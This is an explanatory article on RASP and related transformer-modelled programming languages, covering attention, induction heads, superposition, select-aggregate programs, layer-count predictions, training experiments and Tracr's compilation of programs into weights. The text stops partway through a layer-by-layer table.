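# Programming languages modelled on transformers, and their use for writing and reading models

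## Why write a transformer's computation as a program?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and predicts the next token at every position. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell what algorithm they implement just by looking at them. Since 2021, researchers have tried to make these algorithms readable by developing small programming languages whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Most of these languages derive from RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021).

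A RASP program for a simple task takes a few lines, and each line corresponds to something a transformer can do. Readers first need to know the parts of a transformer to see this correspondence.

### One pass through a transformer

A transformer that has learned to continue repeated patterns should predict B after the input A B C A. In this example, the vocabulary contains only these three letters and a beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, which precedes every input, so the model receives five tokens.

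Each token enters as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose place identifies the token. If the vocabulary runs BOS, A, B, C, the letter A is (0, 1, 0, 0). An embedding matrix turns this into a longer or shorter list of numbers, a second embedding does the same for the position, and the model adds the two. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of recipes for building transformers by hand, write the starting vector at position $i$ as

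$$z_i = \mathrm{we}(x_i) + \mathrm{pe}(i),$$

where $\mathrm{we}$ is the word embedding and $\mathrm{pe}$ the position embedding.

This vector is the start of the residual stream, which runs from the network's input to its output at each position. Every layer computes a result from the stream and adds it back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel between layers because it does no processing itself.

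Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. Attention moves information between positions, and nothing else in the network does. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ at every position. Queries and keys settle how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and the value is what it takes:

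$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

Here $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the key vectors. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If one head, at the last A, gives B a score of 4 and the other four positions a score of 0, then B gets about 93 percent of the weight and each of the others gets 1.7 percent. The result $c_i$ is mostly the value vector at B, plus a little of the value vectors at the other four positions. After one more matrix multiplication, the head adds it to the residual stream at the last A.

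Language models also apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every position later than $i$ to minus infinity, making its weight zero. The first A can attend to BOS and to itself but not to the B that follows it. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works at each position separately, using the same weights at every position. It computes $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The MLP at the last A can use information from B only if an attention head has already moved it there.

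Before each of these steps, most current models apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts the results by learned constants. This makes training more stable, but it also makes the computation harder to write down cleanly, because the divisor depends on all the entries, including those irrelevant to the calculation at hand. Some theoretical constructions leave layer normalisation out.

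After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary item, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the computation has worked, B has the highest score at the last A.

The beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) is useful because it has no content of its own. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing to retrieve. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, certain heads put it on the first token in that case. Weiss and colleagues point to a second use, in counting. An attention head outputs an average, and the number of matches cannot be read from an average over the matching positions alone. But if the head spreads its weight equally over BOS and $k$ matches, BOS receives exactly $1/(k+1)$ of the weight, and an MLP can compute $k$ from that. Without BOS, the same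 count takes an extra head.

### Hard and soft attention

A programmer would like to write "take the value at that position", but softmax attention mixes the values at all unmasked positions. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) explains that a softmax weight cannot equal 0 unless there is a mask, or 1 unless there is only one position. Theorists therefore often assume hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position. When several positions tie, unique-hard attention picks one of them, such as the leftmost, and average-hard attention splits the weight equally among them. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives average-hard attention from softmax by dividing all scores by a temperature and letting the temperature go to zero.

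If the best score exceeds every other by $\gamma$, the hard and soft attention weights over $n$ positions differ in total by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$, a bound that Yang and colleagues use throughout their recipes. For the head above, with $n = 5$ and $\gamma = 4$, the bound is 0.18 and the true difference is 0.14. If the input grows to 500 positions and the scores stay the same, B's share of the weight drops from 93 percent to about 10 percent. A transformer can thus follow a hard-attention program closely on short inputs but diverge from it on long ones, unless its scores grow with the length.

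*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) describes how softmax and average-hard attention each have an ability the other lacks: average-hard attention can ignore a position completely, while softmax can give several positions unequal weights. Language designers have to choose between the two, and they have made different choices.

### A circuit found by hand

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's internals to work out how it produces its behaviour. They look for "features, circuits, and learned algorithms" (*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, 2026). A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a circuit is a group of connected components that together do one job. Elhage and colleagues compared the work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled binary.

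"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" is best known for identifying the induction head, the mechanism that continues A B C A with B. The paper begins with transformers that have only attention layers. In a one-layer model, every head reduces to a table of three-token associations, such as "keep" somewhere earlier, "in" now, and "mind" next. These tables can be written out in full, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table has some 2.5 billion entries. The model's algorithm was therefore known, but the model was still far too large for a person to keep track of.

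Two layers gave something different. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weight matrices to measure how strongly each second-layer head drew on each first-layer head. In the model they took apart, only one first-layer head mattered to the second layer, and it acted only through the keys. That head attended mainly to the previous token. On A B C A the mechanism runs as follows:

1. The first-layer head copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The residual stream at B now also records that an A came before.
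2. The second-layer head forms its query from the current token, the last A, and its keys from the recorded predecessors. The match is at B.
3. The head copies the token it finds there, which raises the output score of B.

To test the account, they fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so the statistics of ordinary language could not help. The heads still attended to the right positions.

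Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, stress that the rule holds whatever A and B are, so it is an algorithm and not a memorised table. They also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more of the text to work from. Their evidence came from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 experiments in which they disabled a head. They rated this evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports causal tests on somewhat larger models. Removing the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial prediction task and badly hurt a 3-billion-parameter model, whereas removing the same number of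 randomly chosen other heads had little effect. This is good evidence that the model relies on induction heads for that task, but it doesn't settle whether they account for most in-context learning.

The weights behind the mechanism can be orderly too. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, for a minimal task and a modified architecture, movement along three dimensions of the weight space accounted for the induction head's formation during training.

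One reason to write a program, rather than settle for a circuit and a sentence of explanation, is that the sentence can be ambiguous. In the string ACABDACDCA, the last A has three earlier matches, followed by C, B and C, so "predict what followed the earlier A" could mean either letter. Yang and colleagues distinguish several variants of this induction task, and the one that uses the most recent match predicts C. A program has to specify which match to use. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, which is that the circuits researchers extract usually hold only for inputs of a particular length and template. They show which parts of the model matter on those inputs, but don't provide an algorithm for inputs of every length.

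### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues could analyse their models by hand partly because the models were tiny and had no MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Larger networks are also hard to analyse because the individual numbers in the residual stream need not have any meaning on their own. Rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would give the same model with entirely different coordinates.

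A network may also represent more features than it has coordinates, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) deliberately produced it in very small networks. One network had two dimensions in which to store five features of differing importance. When the features were nearly always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. When directions are not at right angles, features interfere, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference is a small problem if features rarely occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially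 with the number of dimensions, so a real network could store a great many features.

The experimenters said it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks. Where it does, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and a single weight links one mixture to another. Each variable in a program has its own name and place, so anyone translating weights into a program has to find the variables before finding the operations.

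### A language with a transformer's limits

A domain-specific language is a programming language made for one kind of job, as SQL is for querying databases. Python is general-purpose and permits programs that no transformer could run, so a Python solution to a task is no evidence that a transformer can solve it. The designers of RASP, a domain-specific language for transformers, wanted a solution written in it to be such evidence, so they tried to make it impossible to write anything that a transformer cannot do in one pass.

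A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs each once, so RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input. To check whether brackets balance, a Python programmer might delete every adjacent pair "()" and repeat until nothing changes. The string "((()))" takes three rounds, and deeper nesting takes more. A RASP programmer must instead find a method with a fixed number of steps, such as comparing the shares of opening and closing brackets up to each point. This restriction applies to a single pass, but a model that writes intermediate text and takes it back as input gets many passes. Yang and colleagues cite a construction that uses these passes to simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer.

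RASP's limits don't exactly match a transformer's. Weiss and colleagues let a program do almost anything at a single position, because a wide enough MLP can approximate practically any function, but a RASP program doesn't show how wide the MLP must be. The 2021 language also lacked some things that softmax can do. The paper's best solution for two kinds of nested brackets, for example, needed an added operation that selects the best match. A RASP program is therefore good evidence that a transformer can do a task, but it doesn't guarantee that one of practical size can.

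The pairing of recurrent neural networks with finite automata inspired the programming language RASP. A recurrent network, the main design for text before transformers, processes one token at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. It resembles a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table giving the next state for each state and input symbol. (Two states are enough to track whether the number of As so far is odd or even.) Researchers extracted automata from trained recurrent networks, used automata to compare what different designs could compute, and built new designs around them. Weiss and colleagues observed that transformers had no such counterpart, and proposed RASP as one. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, and its steps run through the layers instead of along the input, so an automaton is a poor model of it.

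### Writing, reading and predicting

People have since put these languages to three uses, which are easy to run together.

The first use is writing models. Compiling a program means turning it into the weights of a transformer that computes the same function. Weiss and colleagues used "compile" more loosely, to mean working out how many layers and heads a program needs and how they connect, without producing the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler of the same name that does produce them. Researchers know a compiled model's mechanism in advance, so they can check the explanations that interpretability tools produce against it.

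Reading a transformer as a program means decompiling it, or turning its weights into a program that computes the same function. This is harder than compiling a program into weights, because a trained network is not guaranteed to have a short equivalent program. *RASP*, a set of course notes by Kwon and Rager (2024), describes a way around this difficulty by constraining the network during training so that it converts directly into code. Huang and colleagues instead decompile small transformers trained in the ordinary way.

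A researcher doesn't need a model's weights to predict what a transformer could learn. They can write a program for the task and infer from it, for example, how many layers would be enough or whether a model trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones.

Success at one of these does not carry over to the others. Huang and colleagues point out that proofs that transformers *can* carry out RASP-like computations do not show that trained models do so in a form people can read. Weiss and colleagues thought that no programming language, including RASP, would be adequate for writing a strong language model. Their remark leaves open whether people could read parts of such a model as programs.

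## How does a RASP program work?

A RASP program turns a sequence into another sequence of the same length. For an input of $n$ tokens, every intermediate result is either a sequence of length $n$ or an $n \times n$ table. A transformer works with the same two shapes, since it keeps one vector per position and computes one attention weight per pair of positions.

The program starts from two sequences. `tokens` is the input, and `indices` holds the position numbers, counted from 0. They stand for the word and position embeddings, which are the only information a transformer has before its first layer.

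`tokens` is a function that returns h, e, l, l, o when its input is "hello". Weiss and colleagues call such a function a sequence operation, or s-op. A RASP program is a chain of definitions that build new s-ops from old ones, and nothing runs until there is an input. Sequences are usually easier to picture than functions, so the examples below give each s-op's value on a particular string.

An elementwise operation works at each position separately, as an MLP does. It can be arithmetic, a comparison or an if-then choice. It can combine several sequences, but only values at the same position. A constant such as 1 counts as a sequence with the same value at every position.

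| Expression | Value on "hello" |
|---|---|
| `tokens` | h, e, l, l, o |
| `indices` | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| `indices + 1` | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| `tokens == "l"` | F, F, T, T, F |
| `tokens if indices % 2 == 0 else "-"` | h, -, l, -, o |

### Select and aggregate

Only one pair of operations moves information between positions. The first half, `select`, takes a sequence of keys $k$, a sequence of queries $q$ and a comparison $\circ$, and returns a selector. This is a table in which row $i$ belongs to the position that reads and column $j$ to the position it may read from:

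$$S_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k_j \circ q_i \text{ holds,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On "hey", `select(indices, indices, <)` picks out, for each position, the positions before it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The other half, `aggregate`, takes a selector and a sequence of values, and averages the selected values in each row. With this selector and the values 1, 2, 3, it returns 0, 1, 1.5. The first position selects nothing, so it gets a default value, here 0. The second selects only the 1, and the third averages 1 and 2. When a row selects exactly one position, RASP returns its value without averaging, which lets a program move letters around.

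A select-aggregate pair corresponds to an attention head. In a transformer, the position pairs marked 1 would get similar high scores and those marked 0 strongly negative scores, so the softmax would divide nearly all its weight equally among the selected positions. The default value has no direct counterpart, because a softmax head always gives weight to at least one position.

A program can also join selectors with `and` and `or`. For example, `select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <)` picks out earlier copies of the current token. Each entry still depends only on the two positions it compares. A program therefore cannot select the nearest earlier copy in one step, because whether a copy is the nearest depends on where the others are.

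### Reversing a sequence

The program for reversing a string has two lines:

```
mirror  = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(mirror, tokens)
```

On "hey" the queries, `length - indices - 1`, are 2, 1, 0. The first position looks for index 2, the second for index 1 and the third for index 0:

$$\text{mirror} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

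Aggregating the tokens with this selector gives y, e, h.

RASP provides `length` as a built-in s-op, but a transformer has to compute it. On the input "hey", the embeddings at the first position hold only the letter h and the number 0. To find the length, the program puts a 1 at position 0 and a 0 everywhere else, averages these values over the whole sequence at every position, and takes the reciprocal. For "hey", the average is 1/3, so the length is 3.

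The whole computation then runs as follows:

1. In layer 1, an attention head averages 1, 0, 0 over all positions, and every position receives 1/3.
2. The MLP of layer 1 inverts this to 3, then subtracts the position's own index and 1, which leaves 2, 1, 0.
3. In layer 2, an attention head uses these numbers as queries, compares them with the indices, and copies the token it finds.

The two heads cannot be in the same layer. All the heads in a layer compute their queries from the residual stream as it stood when the layer began, and at the start of layer 1 no position holds the input's length yet. The program needs a second layer because it has to work for inputs of any length. If every input had five letters, the query could be 4 minus the index, and one layer would be enough.

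An experiment with one-layer models fits this reasoning, though not perfectly. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained the models to reverse strings made from two letters, with lengths in a limited range such as 31 to 40. The models were perfect or nearly perfect within that range and failed on both shorter and longer strings. However, the models wrote their answers one token at a time, which gave them more steps than the single pass that RASP describes, so the experiment doesn't directly test the two-layer prediction.

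### Counting matches

The remaining operation, `selector_width`, counts the positions selected in each row of a selector. Applying it to `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` performs the histogram task, which is to count how many times each token occurs in the input. For "hello", it returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple argument for why attention cannot count with averages alone. If an input is written twice in a row, every count doubles, but every average stays the same. A transformer layer without position information therefore produces the same output for both inputs and must be wrong on at least one, so counting requires something in the sequence that occurs exactly once.

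BOS does. The program adds it to every row of the selector and aggregates a sequence with a 1 at BOS and 0 elsewhere. A position with $k$ matches other than BOS then receives $w = 1/(k+1)$, so $k = 1/w - 1$, and a value of 0.25 means three matches. For the input BOS, a, b, b, c, the selector with BOS added is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

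The BOS weights in the rows are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2. Inverting each weight and subtracting 1 gives 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1. One attention head does the averaging and the MLP after it does the arithmetic, so the program needs one layer and one head.

Without BOS, position 0 holds an ordinary token that may be a real match. The program still adds position 0 to every row and subtracts 1 at the end, but it needs a second head to check whether the original selector had already picked position 0. If so, the program adds the 1 back. On "aba", each row contains two positions after position 0 is added, so subtracting 1 gives 1, 1, 1. The check returns 1, 0, 1, and the sum is 2, 1, 2. Both heads read only the original input, so they fit in one layer.

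### Counting the counts

The double histogram task asks, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. In BOS, a, b, b, c, the letters a and c each occur once and b occurs twice, so the answer is 2 for a and c and 1 for both copies of b. A program for it can reuse the histogram:

```
same   = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count  = selector_width(same)
repeat = aggregate(same and select(indices, indices, <), 1)
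first  = (repeat == 0)
peers  = select(count, count, ==) and select(first, True, ==)
answer = selector_width(peers)
```

`count` is 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, as before. `repeat` averages a constant 1 over earlier copies of the same token, so it is 1 wherever there is one and 0 by default elsewhere. Only the second b has an earlier copy, which makes `first` T, T, T, F, T. The selector `peers` then links each position to the positions with an equal count, leaving out repeats so that b is not counted twice:

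$$\text{peers} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

`selector_width` counts the entries in each row by again adding BOS. The BOS weights are 1, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3, which give counts of 0, 2, 1, 1 and 2, though the 0 at BOS is not meaningful.

### From a program to a number of layers

The dependencies between a program's lines determine how many layers it needs. `tokens` and `indices` need no layers. Each `aggregate` becomes an attention head and must go in a later layer than anything its selector or values depend on. An elementwise operation goes into the MLP of the earliest layer where its inputs are available, so it adds no layer. Heads that don't depend on each other can share a layer, and two aggregations in the same layer with the same selector can share a head.

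In the double histogram, `count` and `repeat` each need a head and depend only on the input, so both heads go into layer 1. `peers` needs a third head, which goes into layer 2 because it uses both results. The program therefore needs two layers and three heads, with at most two heads in any one layer. RASP's software calculates these numbers automatically. For a language with several types of bracket, each of which must balance independently, it arrived at two layers and three heads, the same size as a transformer that Bhattamishra and colleagues had designed by hand in 2020.

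These numbers are upper bounds. A transformer of this size is enough if its vectors and MLPs are wide enough, but a more efficient program might need a smaller one. The automatic assignment can also be wasteful, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that transformers built from RASP programs often have more layers than they need.

Weiss and colleagues also used the dependency rules to reason about transformer design. Press and colleagues had found in 2020 that moving MLP layers towards the start of a language model made it worse, while moving attention layers there made it better, as long as the two still alternated in the middle. In RASP terms, elementwise operations before the first `aggregate` achieve little because each position has only its own token and index to work on. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the finding,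 so it does not test RASP.

Weiss and colleagues also used RASP to assess designs that save time by letting each position attend to only some of the others. A RASP program can sort a sequence of any length with a fixed number of layers and heads. Each position counts how many tokens belong before it, which on "hello" gives 1, 0, 2, 3, 4, and another head moves each letter to the place given by its count. Sorting $n$ items takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations, so attention must be able to use at least that many of its $n^2$ comparisons. Weiss and colleagues concluded that designs restricted to fewer comparisons lose real computing power.

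### What a program leaves out

A RASP program does not specify the width of the vectors or the weights of the MLPs, so it can hide most of the resources a computation needs.

In `selector_width`, a single line of RASP turns $1/(k+1)$ back into $k$ for inputs of any length. But Yehudai and colleagues proved that a ReLU MLP needs a width proportional to $n$ to compute $1/x$ accurately enough to tell all counts up to $n$ apart. The weights $1/100$ and $1/101$ are much closer together than $1/2$ and $1/3$, but the MLP must map each pair to numbers one unit apart. A transformer of fixed size therefore can't run the program on arbitrarily long inputs.

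The RASP program for counting is the same whatever the model's size or vocabulary, but how well a transformer counts also depends on the width of its embedding. If the width is at least the size of the vocabulary, each token can have its own direction, which allows a simpler method. A head averages over all positions to get each token's share of the input, and a modest MLP extracts the relevant share. With a larger vocabulary, the directions overlap and the counts interfere with each other. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers with embeddings of 16, 32 and 64 dimensions to count the tokens in a sequence, using vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. The error grew with the vocabulary, and once the vocabulary was far enough above the embedding width, the models did no better than guessing the average count. More layers and heads delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

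RASP's selectors also leave out the unequal weights that softmax attention can give. These weights are useful for checking nested brackets of two types, the Dyck-2 language. In "([)]" the brackets of each type balance separately, but the string is wrong because the round bracket closes before the square one inside it. A checker must therefore match each closing bracket with its opening bracket.

In the 2021 language, the program finds a closing bracket's partner indirectly. It works out how deeply nested each bracket is, then numbers the brackets at each depth from left to right. The brackets in "(())()" have depths 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and get the numbers 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4. A closing bracket's partner is the bracket at the same depth with the number just before its own. This takes four layers with up to two heads each.

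For this task, Weiss and colleagues added a hypothetical operation, `select_best`, which scores each selected position and keeps only the one with the highest score. If the score is the position's index, a closing bracket can attend directly to the last opening bracket at its depth, and the program shrinks to three layers with one head each. Softmax attention can do something similar by giving later positions higher scores, so the shorter program is the better estimate of how many layers and heads a transformer needs.

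### Training transformers at the predicted sizes

A bound derived from a program does not guarantee that training will find a solution of that size. To test whether it does, Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks and trained four transformers on each task, with the number of layers and heads that the program predicted. Besides the tasks above, the eight included listing the distinct tokens from most to least frequent, and labelling every prefix of a bracket string as balanced, still completable or already wrong, for one bracket type (Dyck-1) and two (Dyck-2). For Dyck-2, they used the size that assumes `select_best`.

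The models had 256-dimensional embeddings and MLPs with 512 hidden units. Training ran for 100 epochs on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens, and testing used a separate set of 1,000 sequences. The alphabet had 100 letters for reversing and sorting, 26 for the counting tasks, and a few symbols for the brackets.

The researchers then repeated the training with one head fewer per layer, with one layer fewer, and with one layer fewer but twice the heads and twice the embedding size. They used the last variant to test whether a model loses accuracy because it has fewer layers or only because it has fewer heads. The table gives test accuracy in percent. A dash marks a figure they did not report because the reduced model would have had no layers or no heads.

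| Task | Predicted layers, heads | Best of four | Average | One head fewer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, heads doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2, 1 | 99.99 | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Histogram with BOS | 1, 1 | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| Histogram without BOS | 1, 2 | 99.97 | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.58 | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.96 | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |
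| Most frequent | 3, 2 | 95.99 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Dyck-1 | 2, 1 | 99.67 | 99.3 | – | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Dyck-2 | 3, 1 | 99.85 | 99.7 | – | 98.8 | 94.1 |

Models of the predicted size reached at least 99.5 percent accuracy on seven of the eight tasks. This is direct evidence that the size is enough for inputs of up to 100 tokens, whatever algorithm the models learned. It is weaker evidence for longer inputs or large vocabularies, since the embedding was more than twice as wide as the largest alphabet.

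The results for smaller models are more mixed. Reversing fits the prediction best. With one layer, its accuracy falls from 99.9 to 23.1 percent, and adding heads raises it only to 41.2 percent. Accuracy also falls sharply on the double histogram. But both bracket tasks stay above 96 percent with a layer removed.

A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a smaller model can't do the task either, because training may have missed a solution that exists. The Dyck-2 row suggests this can happen. With a layer removed, the models with more heads and wider embeddings reached 94.1 percent accuracy, compared with 98.8 percent for the models without them, although extra capacity should not reduce what a model can compute.

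Removing one of the two layers barely affects a transformer's performance at sorting. Weiss and colleagues found that the one-layer models spread their attention fairly evenly over the whole input. The models seemed to have learned a bucket sort, which counts how often each letter occurs and uses the counts to fill in the output. If the input contains one e, one h, two l's and one o, then position 3, counting from 0, must hold an l, and an MLP can compute this from the counts and the position's index. This works because the alphabet has only 100 letters. The RASP program doesn't rely on a small alphabet, but it needs a second layer.

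### Does a trained model follow the program?

The sorting models show that a transformer of the predicted size, or smaller, can solve a task using a method other than the RASP program's. Weiss and colleagues therefore also compared their trained models' attention patterns with the programs' selectors. They recorded a match for only one of the eight tasks, the histogram with BOS, where the trained head attended to BOS and to the copies of the current token.

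For reversing, the transformer's attention partly matched the RASP program. In the plotted example, the second-layer head followed the mirror selector perfectly. The first-layer head should have spread its attention evenly to compute the length, but it attended most to the last position. It may have been reading that position's index, which is the length minus 1 and just as useful. A softmax head can find the last position by giving higher scores to higher indices, a graded choice that RASP's selectors can't express.

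"Thinking Like Transformers" also tested whether a transformer can follow a program when trained to do so. For the double histogram, sorting and most-frequent tasks, training penalized every difference between the model's attention weights and the program's selectors. After 250 epochs, the three models got 99.9, 99.0 and 99.9 percent of output tokens right, and their attention resembled the selectors. So real attention heads can produce these patterns while the model solves the task. The most-frequent result also suggests that the predicted size was adequate, and that ordinary training reached only 96 percent because it failed to find the solution, though the longer training may account for some of the gain.

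These results don't establish that a model trained in the ordinary way runs the program. In the three supervised cases, the penalty trained the model to match the program's attention patterns, and in the others, the evidence is that the model's patterns resemble the program's. An attention pattern shows where a head reads, but not what it copies or what the MLP does with it. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that a transformer can handle even Dyck languages (balanced brackets) well, including on unfamiliar inputs, without attention patterns that show any structure specific to parsing them. Patterns that look interpretable can also be misleading.

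Transformers trained on the histogram task, the one clear match, do not always count the way the RASP program does. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer, one-head models on sequences of 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32, varying the embedding width, the MLP width and the form of attention. The models counted in two ways. In relation-based counting, attention compares tokens and the result appears along a single direction, much as in RASP. In inventory-based counting, attention mostly mixes the tokens together, and the MLP stores the whole alphabet and looks up the count of the current token.

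The method a model could use depended on details that RASP omits. With BOS and softmax attention, an MLP with one or two hidden units was enough. Without BOS, softmax models did well only when the embedding and the MLP each had about as many dimensions as the alphabet had letters, the size a stored inventory requires. With neither BOS nor softmax, a single head could compare and count, because the attention weights no longer had to sum to 1. RASP's program for the case without BOS uses two heads, so its bound on the number of heads is not tight for attention without softmax.

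Even the models with BOS did not match the program exactly. In one that reached 99.9 percent, the weight on BOS tracked the count, as RASP would predict. But the head gave low weight to copies of the current token and high weight to the other tokens, the reverse of the program's selector. This also works, because more copies of the current token leave fewer heavily weighted tokens competing with BOS, so BOS gets a larger share of the attention. The small MLP was enough because the model only had to score the right count above the other possible counts, not compute $1/x$ as a number.

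A model can thus have the predicted size and use of BOS but still compute the count another way. To find out what a particular model does, researchers have to start from its weights, as Huang and colleagues did in 2026 when they recovered RASP-like programs from small trained transformers.

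## How is a program turned into transformer weights?

Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind built Tracr, a compiler that calculates every transformer weight directly from the program. A compiled transformer is never trained, so it follows its program by construction.

The user gives Tracr a program, written in a version of RASP embedded in Python, along with the vocabulary and the maximum input length. In principle, a RASP program works for any vocabulary and any input length, but Tracr builds tables with an entry for every value a variable can take, so the list of values has to be finite.

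The main example is `frac_prevs`, which computes the share of tokens up to each position that are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. The selector `prevs` lets each position read from itself and everything before it, so the averages of `is_x` are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

### Six steps from code to matrices

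Tracr first turns the program into a graph, with `tokens` and `indices` at the start, the output at the end and a node for each operation in between. In `frac_prevs`, one path to the output runs from `tokens` through `is_x`, and another from `indices` through `prevs`.

The second step is to list the values each node can take. If the vocabulary is x and y and the maximum length is three, `is_x` can be 0 or 1 and the share of x's can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr does this with simple rules, so it sometimes lists values that never occur. For example, it lets any count over five positions range from 0 to 5, even a count of the tokens smaller than the current one, which can't exceed 4. The extra value wastes a little space but is otherwise harmless.

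Third, Tracr translates each node separately into a piece of a transformer, using a library of hand-designed blocks. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, and a select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head.

Fourth, it assigns the blocks to layers. Finding the smallest arrangement is a hard optimisation problem, so Tracr uses a heuristic. It measures the longest path from the input to each node, places the node after everything else on that path, and merges steps that can run in parallel. The arrangement is correct but sometimes larger than necessary, as `frac_prevs` shows. Attention comes before the MLP in every layer, but the head needs `is_x`, which an MLP computes. Tracr therefore leaves the first attention layer empty, puts `is_x` in the first MLP and the head in layer 2, and leaves the last MLP empty. One layer would have been enough, because the token's one-hot vector already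 has an entry equal to `is_x`, which a head could average directly.

The fifth step builds the residual stream by giving each s-op its own block of dimensions, orthogonal to all the others, and concatenating the blocks. Each block stays reserved through the whole network, even if only one operation reads it.

Up to this point Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft. Lindner and colleagues compare it to assembly language, which sits between source code and the machine code that a processor runs. Craft is a small linear-algebra library in which every dimension has a name, such as `tokens:x` or `is_x`. The block for `is_x` maps the token dimensions to the dimension `is_x`, and whoever writes it needn't know where those dimensions lie in the full stream. Craft fills in zeros for all the other dimensions.

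In the sixth and last step, Tracr combines the heads that share a layer, does the same for the MLPs, and writes out ordinary query, key, value and output matrices. The result is a model in Haiku, a neural-network library. Only this step depends on Haiku, so a programmer who wants to use another transformer implementation can leave the other steps unchanged.

### One input, layer by layer

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b, c and x, the maximum length is five, and the input is BOS, x, a, c, x. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, which Lindner and colleagues list by name. Twelve hold the input: six for the tokens (the four letters, BOS and a padding token), five for the positions, and one, called `one`, for the constant 1. The other two, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, start at 0.

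| Dimension | Written by | BOS | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:bos` | embedding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
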